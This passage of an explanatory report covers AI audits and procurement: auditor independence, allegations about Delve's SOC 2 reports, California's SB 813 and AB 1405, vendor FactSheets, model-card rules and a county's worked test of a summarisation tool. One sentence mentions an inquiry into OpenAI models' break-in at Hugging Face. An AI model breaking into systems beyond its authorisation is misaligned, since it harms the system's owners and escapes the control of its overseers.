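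Increasing inspections alone had much less effect. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe another part of the project in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a report to their funder. Retired staff of the regulator roughly doubled inspections, from two a year to four. Factories received more citations, but in the preliminary analysis their pollution did not fall significantly.

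J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat's regulator reformed its audits in 2015 and now requires random assignment of auditors. Other industries would have to adapt the method. Two engineers can measure the same chimney ten days apart and expect similar readings, but an AI vendor may have changed its model in that time. Someone who back-checks an AI audit would need access to the version that the auditor tested, and a test that gives similar results when repeated.

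### Which inspectors report more violations

An auditor's independence can also vary within a single firm. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) studied almost 17,000 audits of labour conditions that one company carried out for global brands at factories in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory, rather than its customer, paid for the audit, and when they had audited the factory before. Better-trained and more experienced teams reported more, as did teams that included a woman. Toffel and Maria Ibáñez later found that US food-safety inspectors cited fewer violations as their working day went on.

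These researchers knew only what the inspectors had written down, so they couldn't test whether the stricter ones were more accurate. In Gujarat, where a second team took its own measurements, the errors mostly favoured the factory, so the inspectors who reported more violations were probably usually closer to the truth. The number of violations doesn't capture one advantage of a returning auditor, who may know a system well enough to find a subtle fault that a newcomer would miss. But a buyer who sees the same individual's signature on a vendor's audit for the fifth year running should not assume that the fifth audit is as independent as the first.

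### The allegations about Delve

AI vendors commonly show their customers SOC 2 audit reports. Delve, a US start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for these audits and promises to make the process much faster with AI. In March 2026 an anonymous author who claimed to work for a Delve customer accused the start-up of helping to produce fake audits.

deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that Delve drafted the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had reviewed the evidence, that accounting firms then signed them, and that the reports were identical from one client to the next. The platform allegedly offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place. The author also describes a public "trust page" that Delve generated for the author's employer before it had done any compliance work. The page listed a penetration test, in which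 specialists try to break into a company's systems, and exercises in recovering lost data. By this account, neither ever happened.

The claims about Delve are allegations by one anonymous author, deepdelver, not findings by a court, a regulator or a professional body. According to deepdelver, Delve denied all of them when customers asked, and says they come from jealous competitors.

Reports can be similar without fraud, because two small software companies that rent servers from the same provider and start from the same policy templates will have similar controls, and auditors use standard wording. Identical test results at companies with different systems would be much harder to explain, as would a conclusion written before the evidence existed. The post links to the reports, so readers don't have to rely on the author's description. The author also admits that the employer knowingly adopted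 inaccurate policies. This is embarrassing, which makes it less likely to be invented, but it is also a reason to want to blame someone else.

If the allegations are true, readers can learn nothing from the reports about the companies' security, because a company with poor controls would have received the same report as one with good controls. To prevent this, whoever sets up a company's controls must not also judge whether they work, a rule that deepdelver accuses Delve of breaking. The price is another parallel with Gujarat, though a weak one. Delve allegedly cut its offer from $15,000 to $6,000 and added a second certification and a penetration test when the customer mentioned a competitor. Software may have made the preparation cheaper, but a buyer can reasonably ask how many hours the auditor spent on the work.

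### What to ask about a signature

The evidence from these cases suggests asking:

- **Who chose and paid the auditor?** The best answer is someone who relies on the result, such as a regulator or a group of customers. If the vendor did, it helps to know whether it changed auditors after a bad report, and how much other work the auditor does for it.
- **What did the auditor examine?** An auditor may have read policies, looked at records that the company selected, or tested a sample that the auditor chose. Only the last of these would have had much chance of exposing PIP's gel.
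- **Who checks the auditor?** An accreditor that reviews an auditor's procedures provides much weaker evidence than one that repeats some of its tests. In Gujarat, the threat of losing certification did not keep reports honest when nobody was taking second measurements.

A bad answer to any one of these questions can make good answers to the others worthless. TÜV SÜD's engineers examined the right dam and got an alarming result, but the firm still signed the stability declaration.

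### Assurance levels for AI audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale for describing how much an audit of a leading AI developer can establish. Their four AI Assurance Levels depend largely on how much the auditor can see and how much it has to take on trust:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak to the properties of a particular system.
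- **Level 2** gives the auditor more non-public information and covers risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At level 4 an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

The scale makes it much easier to tell what an auditor examined. Only level 4 guarantees against a client that deceives its auditor, as PIP did, and no AI auditor can offer level 4. Readers of a level 1 audit therefore depend on the developer's honesty, however careful the auditor was. The paper also recommends that a finding lapse when its assumptions stop being true, for instance because the developer has changed the model.

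Brundage and colleagues treat who should pay auditors as a question of independence, separate from the levels. They would require auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They want auditors overseen by a body like the one for auditors of US public companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Many of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could benefit if audits became standard, though the proposals on disclosure and payment would constrain those organisations too.

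A company's money can influence an AI evaluation even when the evaluator receives no fee. METR's inquiry into the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of tokens, the units developers use to charge for model use. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for them. An evaluator could hardly investigate a company's models without using them, so this arrangement isn't evidence of bias. But it gives the company some control over how much testing the evaluator can afford, so readers should know about it.

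### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

SB 813, one of two laws on AI auditors that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a category of "independent verification organizations" that the state will recognise as experts in assessing AI risks. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not oblige any developer to hire a verifier. The text gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for choosing verifiers and the procedures for suspending them.

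A verifier may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. This rules out the crudest arrangement, in which the company pays only if it passes. The company can still choose its verifier and switch to a more lenient one the following year, which gives verifiers an incentive to be lenient. Random assignment removed that incentive in Gujarat.

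The law is less clear about what a verifier will examine. It defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. These resemble the quality system that TÜV Rheinland reviewed. The agency must also consider whether a verifier can assess the risks of an AI system in operation, so some verifiers may test the models directly. Buyers will have to find out which kind of work a given signature covers.

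The agency can suspend or remove verifiers for conflicts of interest, poor records or false statements in audit reports. Verifiers must report each year on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding. The law doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of the verifiers' tests. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft would have set up a state commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards, but the final text doesn't include one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the law sensibly treats an audit that followed its standards as relevant to the case but not decisive.

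The second law, AB 1405, covers more auditors and is compulsory for them. By 1 January 2029 the state must open a public registry, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering, according to the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Each audit report must contain a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. Auditors may not take on an audit if they have a financial or other interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not seek a job with the company during the audit. Earlier drafts would have banned them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards.

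Members of the public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency may investigate, remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the Attorney General. Buyers will be able to look up an auditor's name in the registry. But complaints are a poor way to discover false audits, as New York City's experience with hiring software suggests, because people harmed by a bad audit seldom know it was bad. Gujarat also had certified auditors and a penalty for false reports. The Delve allegations involve SOC 2 reports, which accounting firms sign, and AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions. It leaves the state's accountancy board to investigate complaints about them.

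Illinois has gone further, with a law signed in July that requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

### The November 2026 recommendations

California may follow. In September Newsom asked a group of experts whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit and require companies building the most powerful systems to have evaluators working inside them (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). An embedded evaluator would see much more than one who visits for ten days, and a company could not as easily hide something until the evaluator left, as PIP did. However, in the study of labour audits, auditors who returned to a factory reported fewer violations, and an evaluator who gets to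 know a developer's staff by working alongside them every day may find it even harder to write an unfavourable report. Rotating the evaluators and having someone other than the developer pay them would reduce that risk.

Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations the state published on 18 November. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. Companies would also need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These proposals are not law. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom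 America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

State standards would fix a weakness of SB 53, which lets each developer choose its own thresholds. An auditor could then report that a model met a limit set by the state. Compulsory testing would also solve the problem that only some vendors seek a badge. But Gujarat's factories already had legal limits and compulsory audits when their auditors were hiding almost two-thirds of the violations. If California's legislature makes independent testing mandatory, the value of the signatures will depend heavily on whether it also stops companies from choosing their own testers and pays someone to repeat the tests.

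## How purchasing officers use vendors' statements

Even a good compliance statement can't prevent a bad purchase unless the buyer reads and acts on it. The most detailed evidence of what buyers do comes from US state and local government. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a form that more than 300 public bodies use to question AI vendors.

### The GovAI FactSheet

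The form, called the AI FactSheet, comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments that began sharing tools for managing AI in 2023 and now has over 600 member organisations. It has 23 open-ended questions about what the product is for, what data it was trained on, how the vendor measures its performance, whether anyone independent has evaluated it, and how the vendor manages risks such as bias. Vendors answer in blank text boxes, at any length. The coalition keeps a searchable public register of completed forms, so a form written for one city may be the first thing another city reads about the product.

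Kuehnert and colleagues analysed 39 forms that vendors had completed by October 2025, some of which were not public. Two researchers with expertise in AI evaluation separately scored each form on four topics, then settled disagreements by discussion. They used a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, on which 1 meant little or no relevant information and 3 meant substantive disclosure. The scores measure how much information vendors gave, not whether it was true.

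The team also interviewed 19 people for about 20 hours in total. Nine worked for vendors with no more than 200 staff. The other ten worked for public agencies, in places ranging from a city of about 20,000 people to a jurisdiction of over five million.

### What vendors disclosed

Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for and where they shouldn't be used, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. Many clearly described a task, such as helping staff process building permits.

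On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, ten the middle score and seven the highest. One vendor wrote that its model had learned from "tens of thousands of images" but didn't specify which images. In a typical middle-scoring answer, the vendor of a permit-review tool said it had trained the tool on municipalities' old project files but didn't name the municipalities. A desert city couldn't tell whether any of the files came from a similar place.

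More than half the forms (21) contained no performance results. In 18 of those, the vendor named or described a measure but gave no number. Other vendors gave numbers that nobody outside the company could interpret, such as 90% accuracy in "internal testing". A city that wanted a chatbot to answer questions about housing benefit would need to know whether the test included any such questions. No vendor reported results on a public test set, so a city couldn't compare two products on the same test or repeat a vendor's test.

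Some vendors answered the performance question with business results. One reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent. The question was loose enough to allow this answer, and a buyer would reasonably want to know the figure, but it does not measure whether the reports are accurate.

### Why the answers were thin

Vendors told the researchers that they saw the form partly as advertising. One wanted more room to show how its product differed from competitors', and another, from a very small company, wanted as many people as possible to see it. Some buyers encouraged this. A finance specialist in a small city said they didn't care about the programming, only about how the product solved the problem. But vendors have to write the same answers for buyers like the AI programme manager in a larger city who was always thinking about training data, because of the risks to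 women and people of colour.

Vendors also worried about competitors, who can sometimes use public-records laws to obtain what a company sends to a government. Several vendors regarded their methods as their main advantage, which is a fair reason not to publish the prompts that control a chatbot but a much weaker reason to withhold an error rate.

In other cases the vendor didn't have the information. Many companies build on a general-purpose model from a developer such as OpenAI and have no access to its training data, so they said they couldn't answer. But this doesn't explain why 21 forms had no performance results, because a company can test its own product on the task it's sold for, even if another company built the underlying model.

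### What agencies did with the forms

Agency staff wanted to use the forms to judge whether a product was good enough for their purposes, but the forms seldom contained the information they needed. Staff often relied instead on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates as a rough sign that a vendor was well run, although these cover the organisation more than the product.

The forms were more useful for starting conversations with vendors. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". That statement is almost worthless as evidence, but an agency can ask who reviews the decisions, how many they see and how often they overrule the software. A privacy specialist described a vendor that had given honest but imperfect answers because it trusted the agency and knew the request wasn't a trap.

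Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that local governments shouldn't expect the FactSheet to support a rigorous technical evaluation, and that the coalition shouldn't base a quality certificate on it alone. They suggest using it to start a discussion, following up with audits, pilots or tests, and encouraging governments to tell each other how past purchases turned out. They present this combined approach as a hypothesis and didn't test whether agencies that use it buy better products.

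Governments sometimes have information about vendors' compliance problems and don't publish it. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is testing AI from six vendors to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the first three months, it sent four of them compliance demands over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials, but didn't announce it. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), Nonalgorithmic's commentary on AI in health care, reports that the records came out only after a campaign group sued for them. Another public body considering one of those vendors would have learned more from the demands than from a FactSheet.

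The study's interviewees were probably more interested in disclosure than most vendors and officials, because all the vendors and many of the officials were already involved with the coalition, and the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts. Vendors outside the coalition may disclose less, although, as the TRUSTe seal showed, the companies that volunteer for a scheme aren't always the better ones. The researchers worked in partnership with the coalition's leaders and volunteered in its meetings, which gave them access but also a stake in the project, though their findings about the form are hardly favorable. They relied on what people told them about using the forms, and didn't follow purchases to see whether a FactSheet ever changed which product an agency bought.

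### Little time, few specialists and weak bargaining power

Purchasing officers don't deserve much of the blame for this. If five vendors bid for a contract and each answers all 23 questions, an officer who spends ten minutes on each answer needs about 19 hours to read the forms, before any follow-up questions. The officer may also have other purchases to handle that week, such as road salt and office furniture.

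Many agencies also have nobody who can tell a good answer from a bad one. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed city employees about buying AI. Kuehnert and colleagues summarise that work as showing that government staff struggle to interpret what vendors write on such forms. The two studies share three authors, so they aren't fully independent. The UK also has a shortage of specialists. When its National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies for a 2024 report, 70% described a lack of skills as a barrier to adopting AI.

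Even an expert buyer can't make a vendor answer. The FactSheet is voluntary unless an agency makes it a condition of bidding, and an agency that does so risks losing bidders. A vendor with thousands of customers can do without a town of 20,000 people. The problem predates chatbots. In 2018 Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman published the results of public-records requests to 42 US agencies, which consistently lacked basic information about the algorithms they were using, such as the data used to train them.

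Public bodies acquire some AI without inviting bids. They can usually make small purchases without a formal tender, staff may start with a free trial, or a vendor may add an AI feature, such as CV ranking, to recruitment software the body already pays for. An agency that requests FactSheets only when it invites bids won't receive them for any of these systems.

### Gate, score, record or starting point

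A buyer can use a vendor's statement in four ways, and each gives vendors a different incentive.

Buyers can require a compliance statement and exclude any vendor that doesn't supply one. For example, vendors now have to submit a FactSheet to join the GovAI Coalition or sell to its member agencies, and the coalition's reviewers mainly check that the form is complete. The easiest way to pass is to write something in every box. A vendor with a defective product can do this as easily as one with a sound product, so passing has a likelihood ratio close to 1, which means it is very weak evidence that the product is sound.

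EU procurement law makes it harder to win a contract with false statements. Companies bidding for larger public contracts can declare on a standard form that they meet conditions such as having paid their taxes. The buyer accepts these declarations at first but must normally get supporting documents from the winning bidder before awarding the contract. The buyer therefore only has to check the winner's evidence, and a winner that lied will probably lose the contract at that stage. The form mostly covers the company rather than the quality of its product, but a buyer could treat claims about AI in the same way.

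Once the high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act apply, a public authority that finds a high-risk system missing from the EU database may not use it. This gives vendors a strong reason to register their systems, but each entry will still rest on the provider's own declaration.

Purchasing officers can also score vendors' statements to compare bidders. Agencies wanted to do this with FactSheets, but the forms rarely contained enough information. Even more complete forms could still mislead them. Suppose an agency gives points for reported accuracy. One vendor reports 95% on a test it wrote itself, and another reports 88% on last year's cases from a similar city. The first vendor gets more points, although the second vendor's figure is much better evidence, so next year both will write their own tests. Giving points for detail would reward long answers. Scores are fairer when every bidder takes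 the same test, but then the agency can compare the test results and no longer needs to score the statements.

An officer may also keep the statement as a record, in case the product fails and someone asks why the city bought it. The FactSheet study doesn't document this use, so what follows is inferred from the officer's incentives. An officer who mainly wants protection has a reason not to ask follow-up questions, because a worrying answer would stay in the file. The vendor then benefits most from a document that looks thorough and contains nothing alarming. But a record that contains specific promises can make scrutiny easier, because the buyer can later compare them with what the product did.

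The interviews best support using the statement as a starting point for questions. This can reward candour, because the agency discusses an admitted weakness with the vendor instead of rejecting it. But it only works if the vendor expects the agency to react that way. The vendor has less reason to expect this when the coalition puts the same form in a public register, where another agency may use it to exclude bidders and a competitor may quote it. A vendor that doesn't know how buyers will use its answers has good reason to write cautiously. An agency could improve the answers at no cost by telling vendors what it will do with them and who else will see them.

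### What US federal agencies must request

In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies what to request when they buy large language models. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), carries out a presidential order against political bias in AI. The memo set out two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to write them into their purchasing policies. In May the Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting officers to include the principles in all new solicitations and orders for these models. OMB's memo runs until December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

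*In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, sets out the minimum that an agency must request, including an acceptable use policy, material to help users, and model, system or data cards. The cards should summarise how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and addressed, and how the model scored on benchmarks. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, agencies must also request a way for users to give feedback. They may ask for more, such as details of training, evaluations and changes that another company has made to the model. But OMB advises them to avoid requiring vendors to reveal model weights and other sensitive technical data.

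The largest developers already publish cards with most of this information, so the minimum request will often get an agency a document it could have downloaded. The request sets no minimum score, and it can be met even if nobody reads the card or the card has no test of the agency's own task. The optional items may matter more. For example, if a company sells an agency a benefits chatbot built on another developer's model, the developer's card won't cover the company's changes.

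Besides documents, the memo requires agencies to give their staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Those reports could reveal problems that no card mentioned, but only the kind the memo covers. A model that gives politically neutral answers may still miscalculate a pension, and software that ranks job applicants without using a language model falls outside the memo.

### The model-card rule for clinical software

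US hospitals have had a stronger right to information, which they are about to lose. Most need certified electronic record software to take part in certain Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to show users 31 facts about the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic, these include who built and funded it, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. Developers have also had to assess and manage the tool's risks. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls these requirements the closest the United States had come to making model cards compulsory for clinical AI.

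In December 2025 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the health department office that runs the certification programme, proposed dropping the cards. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revised seven, according to ONC's fact sheet *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels in a letter to ONC about the plan. A large majority of the public comments on the cards opposed removing them.

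The final rule, which ONC released on 26 October 2026, removed 14 criteria instead of 34, but it still ended the model-card and risk-management requirements. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review for Congress, confirms that most of the rule takes effect on 28 December.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. The department expects savings of $1.55 billion, but *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) gives that figure for the whole rule, so it isn't an estimate of what the cards cost.

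ONC is probably right that clinicians ignore the cards. A doctor responding to a sepsis alert won't stop to read about the model's training data. But some commenters replied that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety. If so, clinicians' lack of interest is weak evidence against the cards, because buyers might still use them. The FDA's review of medical devices is only a partial substitute, because many of these tools fall outside it. Epic's sepsis model, which had no FDA clearance, shows why a buyer might want to know how a vendor had validated its product.

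Neither argument shows how often hospital buyers used the cards or whether the cards changed a purchase. Vendors in the FactSheet study answered questions about data and performance poorly, which gives some reason for doubt. But they were volunteers answering open-ended questions, while the health rule required specific facts from every developer of certified software with such a tool. Kuehnert and colleagues call for research on whether compulsory disclosure produces better answers than voluntary disclosure. Removing the rule after less than two years makes that harder to find out for clinical software.

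From 28 December, hospitals that want the 31 facts will have to ask for them, most likely when negotiating a contract. A large hospital group can probably still get them, because vendors don't want to lose its business. A small rural hospital that needs the same sepsis alert has much less bargaining power and fewer staff who know what to ask.

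## Turning a vendor's statement into evidence a buyer can rely on

A buyer can improve on a vendor's statement in six steps, and a hypothetical purchase shows what they require. A county wants software that summarizes a family's social-work case notes on one page for a social worker to read before a home visit. It expects to produce about 6,000 summaries a year. Its greatest fear is that a summary will omit something like a court order barring a violent former partner from the home.

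The vendor claims that its summaries are 99% accurate, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 contain a serious error, that it has a SOC 2 Type 2 report, and that a neighbouring county is a satisfied customer.

### Step 1: Match the statement's scope to the purchase

The county first asks what the vendor tested and compares it with what the county would be using.

| | What the vendor tested | What the county would use |
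|---|---|---|
| Version | 2.4 | 3.0, which runs on a newer language model |
| Use | Summaries for hospital doctors | Summaries for social workers before home visits |
| Population | Notes in English about one adult patient | Notes about whole families, some partly in Spanish |

The vendor's figures may be accurate, but none of the test conditions match the buyer's use. A hospital record concerns one patient, while a family's file may describe four children, and the software must not mix up their injuries.

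The county could ask for results on version 3.0, use the software only for the kind of notes the vendor tested, or continue and treat the accuracy claims as untested. The second option is the easiest but would rule out almost every file, so the county chooses the third. The whole process takes an afternoon. It has failed if nobody at the vendor can say which version produced the figures. It can also fail after the purchase if staff start using the summaries for something else, such as court reports.

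### Step 2: Sort the claims by who tested them

| Claim | Who tested it, and on what | What the county can see |
|---|---|---|
| 99% accurate | The vendor, on sentences from hospital summaries | One number |
| Serious errors in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries | Nobody; the vendor counted customers' complaints | One number |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | An accounting firm, on security controls | The full report, under a confidentiality agreement |
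| Satisfied neighbouring county | That county, on its own case notes | Whatever its staff are willing to share |

Of the four, the neighbour's experience is the best evidence of the summaries' quality, although it looks the least official. The complaints figure is the weakest, because social workers can't complain about omissions they don't notice.

Sorting also shows what the vendor counted. If 99% of sentences are correct and mistakes occur independently, about 18% of 20-sentence summaries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^20). The choice of measure can matter as much. The DC Office of Contracting and Procurement's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Procurement Handbook* (2025) includes a sample FactSheet for software that classifies sounds. The software scores 0.968 out of 1 on one measure and 0.357 out of 1 on another, and a vendor could advertise only the higher score without saying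 anything false.

The county can sort every claim or only those that could change its decision. Sorting only those takes perhaps two hours per vendor and leaves out little that matters. A form helps if it records separately whether the vendor provided an item and whether the item is adequate, as the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* does in two columns. If the officer ticks off the first column but leaves the second blank, they have only checked that the documents exist.

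### Step 3: Request what is missing

The county now asks the vendor for three things:

- **The full audit report, with its exceptions.** An exception is a case in which the auditor found that a control had not worked, for instance because former employees could still log in. That matters a great deal for children's records, and a badge on a website would not reveal it.
- **Known failures.** The vendor should describe the notes its software handles badly, such as long files, scanned pages or families in which two people share a name.
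- **The incident history.** The county needs a broad definition, or the vendor may omit any complaint it disputes. The DC Office of Contracting and Procurement counts any claim, complaint or report that alleges harm or near harm. The county should also ask how many customers the vendor has, because five incidents mean something different with two customers than with 500.

The county can save everyone work by asking only the leading bidder, as long as it keeps a second bidder available until it has read the answers. The bidder will usually answer more fully under a confidentiality agreement, but the agreement may stop the county from sharing the answers with other buyers, and the county's lawyers must check that it complies with public-records law. The requests might take a day of staff time and delay the purchase by two or three weeks.

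An answer of "no known failures" is a bad sign. All software that summarises free text makes some mistakes, so the vendor either hasn't looked for them or doesn't want to disclose them. The county should therefore tell bidders beforehand that admitting a weakness won't disqualify them.

### Step 4: Test the product on the county's own cases

The county picks 300 closed files at random, one per family, and has the software summarise them. Experienced social workers first agree that a serious error is any omission or misstatement that could have changed what a social worker did, then compare each summary with its file. The vendor doesn't see the files in advance. Because the files are confidential, the county runs the test on its own systems or signs a data agreement first.

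Suppose the reviewers find no serious errors. That doesn't show that the error rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate is likely to be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent summaries are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If 300 cases produce no serious errors, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. Software that made serious errors in 1% of cases would get through 300 cases without one only about 5% of the time.

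The table assumes that comparing a summary with its file takes half an hour.

| Claim about the error rate | Clean cases needed | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3% | 100 | 50 hours |
| Under 1% | 300 | 150 hours |
| Under 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 hours |
| Under 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 150,000 hours, or about 83 working years |

The bound rises to about 4.7/*n* after one error and 6.3/*n* after two, so two serious errors in 300 summaries would support only the claim that the serious error rate is under 2.1%.

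The county can't afford to confirm the vendor's claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries contain a serious error, but it may be able to refute it. If the claim were true, the chance of finding two or more serious errors in 300 summaries would be less than 4%. Checking 300 summaries would cost a tenth as much as confirming the claim, and finding two serious errors would be a good reason to reject it.

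The rule also assumes that the reviewers notice every error. The county can check this by secretly planting mistakes in 20 extra summaries. If the reviewers catch only 16 of them, they are finding about 80% of errors, and 300 clean cases support a bound of about 1.25% instead of 1%. If they catch fewer than half, the county should retrain them or give them more time before relying on their results. The test is also unreliable if the vendor corrects the software after seeing the failures and then reports a perfect score on the same files.

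At $45 an hour, 150 hours of reviewing costs $6,750. A test of 100 files costs a third as much but can support only a claim that the error rate is under 3%. Either way, the county has to decide what rate it can accept. An error rate of 1% would mean 60 serious errors a year in 6,000 summaries. The handbook recommends comparing AI with a person doing the same task, so the county could also have the reviewers check some summaries written by social workers. If 4% of those contain serious errors, the software may be an improvement, but staff should still open the full file before deciding whether a child is safe at home.

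### Applying the rule to Pieces Technologies

In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' records. At least four large Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. After an investigation, the attorney general concluded that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have deceived hospitals.

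To support that claim under the 3/*n* rule, someone would have to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no severe hallucinations. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, enough for such a check. But only summaries that someone has checked count towards *n*. If the advertised rate was right, all 5.4 million contained fewer than 54 severe hallucinations, which would be very hard to find.

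Summaries of the same patient are not independent either, because a mistake in Monday's summary may reappear in Tuesday's. The first million summaries announced by Pieces Technologies (2023) covered just over 72,000 patients, or about 14 summaries each. At the time, the company reported a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1%, a claim that 3,000 cases with no severe hallucinations could support. Its later figure was a hundred times lower. The software may have improved, or the company may have changed how it defined or counted severe hallucinations, and a hospital couldn't tell which from the two percentages.

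The settlement addresses that problem by requiring Pieces to disclose what its accuracy measures mean and how it calculates them, and to tell customers about known limitations and risks (HIPAA Journal, *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*). Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the figures (Kelley Drye, *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*). The agreement runs for five years and includes no fine.

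Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and maintains that it reported its hallucination rate accurately. It told The HIPAA Journal that the settlement concerned only how it reported that rate, not the safety of its products, and that the industry has no common system for classifying such errors by severity. That last point is fair, but it is also a reason for a vendor to define its terms before advertising a rate. The settlement is not a court finding and doesn't establish the true rate.

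A hospital could have tested the claim by checking 300 randomly chosen summaries rather than 300,000. If the advertised rate was right, the chance of finding even one severe hallucination among them was about 0.3%, so finding one would have been strong evidence against the claim.

Independent tests of similar software are still small. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a trial in which doctors gave detailed safety feedback on 100 AI-written summaries. They judged one likely to cause moderate harm and none likely to cause severe harm. This result is encouraging, but 100 cases can support only the claim that the severe-harm rate is under 3%, and only if those summaries were typical of the rest.

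### Step 5: Write the claims into the contract

A claim in a brochure may be hard to enforce, so the county should turn the claims it relies on into contract terms. Most governments will find little to copy in their existing contracts. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They found that 77% were boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency, such as audit rights, and 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability. One of their examples is the fraud-detection system that Michigan bought for unemployment benefits. It wrongly accused more than 34,000 people between 2013 and 2015, and its contract had no meaningful provision for an independent audit of its performance.

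Buyers can start from a public template. The table compares the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) with the addendum in the Washington, DC, handbook.

| | EU model clauses | DC addendum |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's earlier statements | The system's intended purpose includes what the vendor wrote in sales materials | The vendor attests that its FactSheet accurately represents the system |
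| Accuracy | The parties fill in the required levels in an annex | The vendor reports accuracy and gives the buyer a way to monitor it |
| Testing | Before delivery, and in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks | No test before delivery, but the vendor must monitor performance |
| Changes | The vendor reassesses the system after a substantial modification | The vendor updates the FactSheet every year and within 30 days of a substantive change |
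| Audits | Once a year or after a substantial modification; the buyer pays unless the vendor has broken the terms, in which case it still pays any outside auditor | The buyer may audit relevant work; the vendor provides access at no extra cost |
| Putting things right | A reasonable period that the buyer sets in the audit report | 10 days after the buyer's notice |

The DC addendum is shorter and easier for a small buyer to enforce, because the vendor has to stand by a document it has already completed and has a fixed deadline for repairs. The EU clauses are better on testing. They also cover sales materials, so a vendor that advertised its software for social work would find it harder to argue later that social work was not an intended use. But the vendor carries out the required assessment itself, with the same three checks as internal control under the AI Act. An outsider examines the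 system only if the buyer uses its right to an audit.

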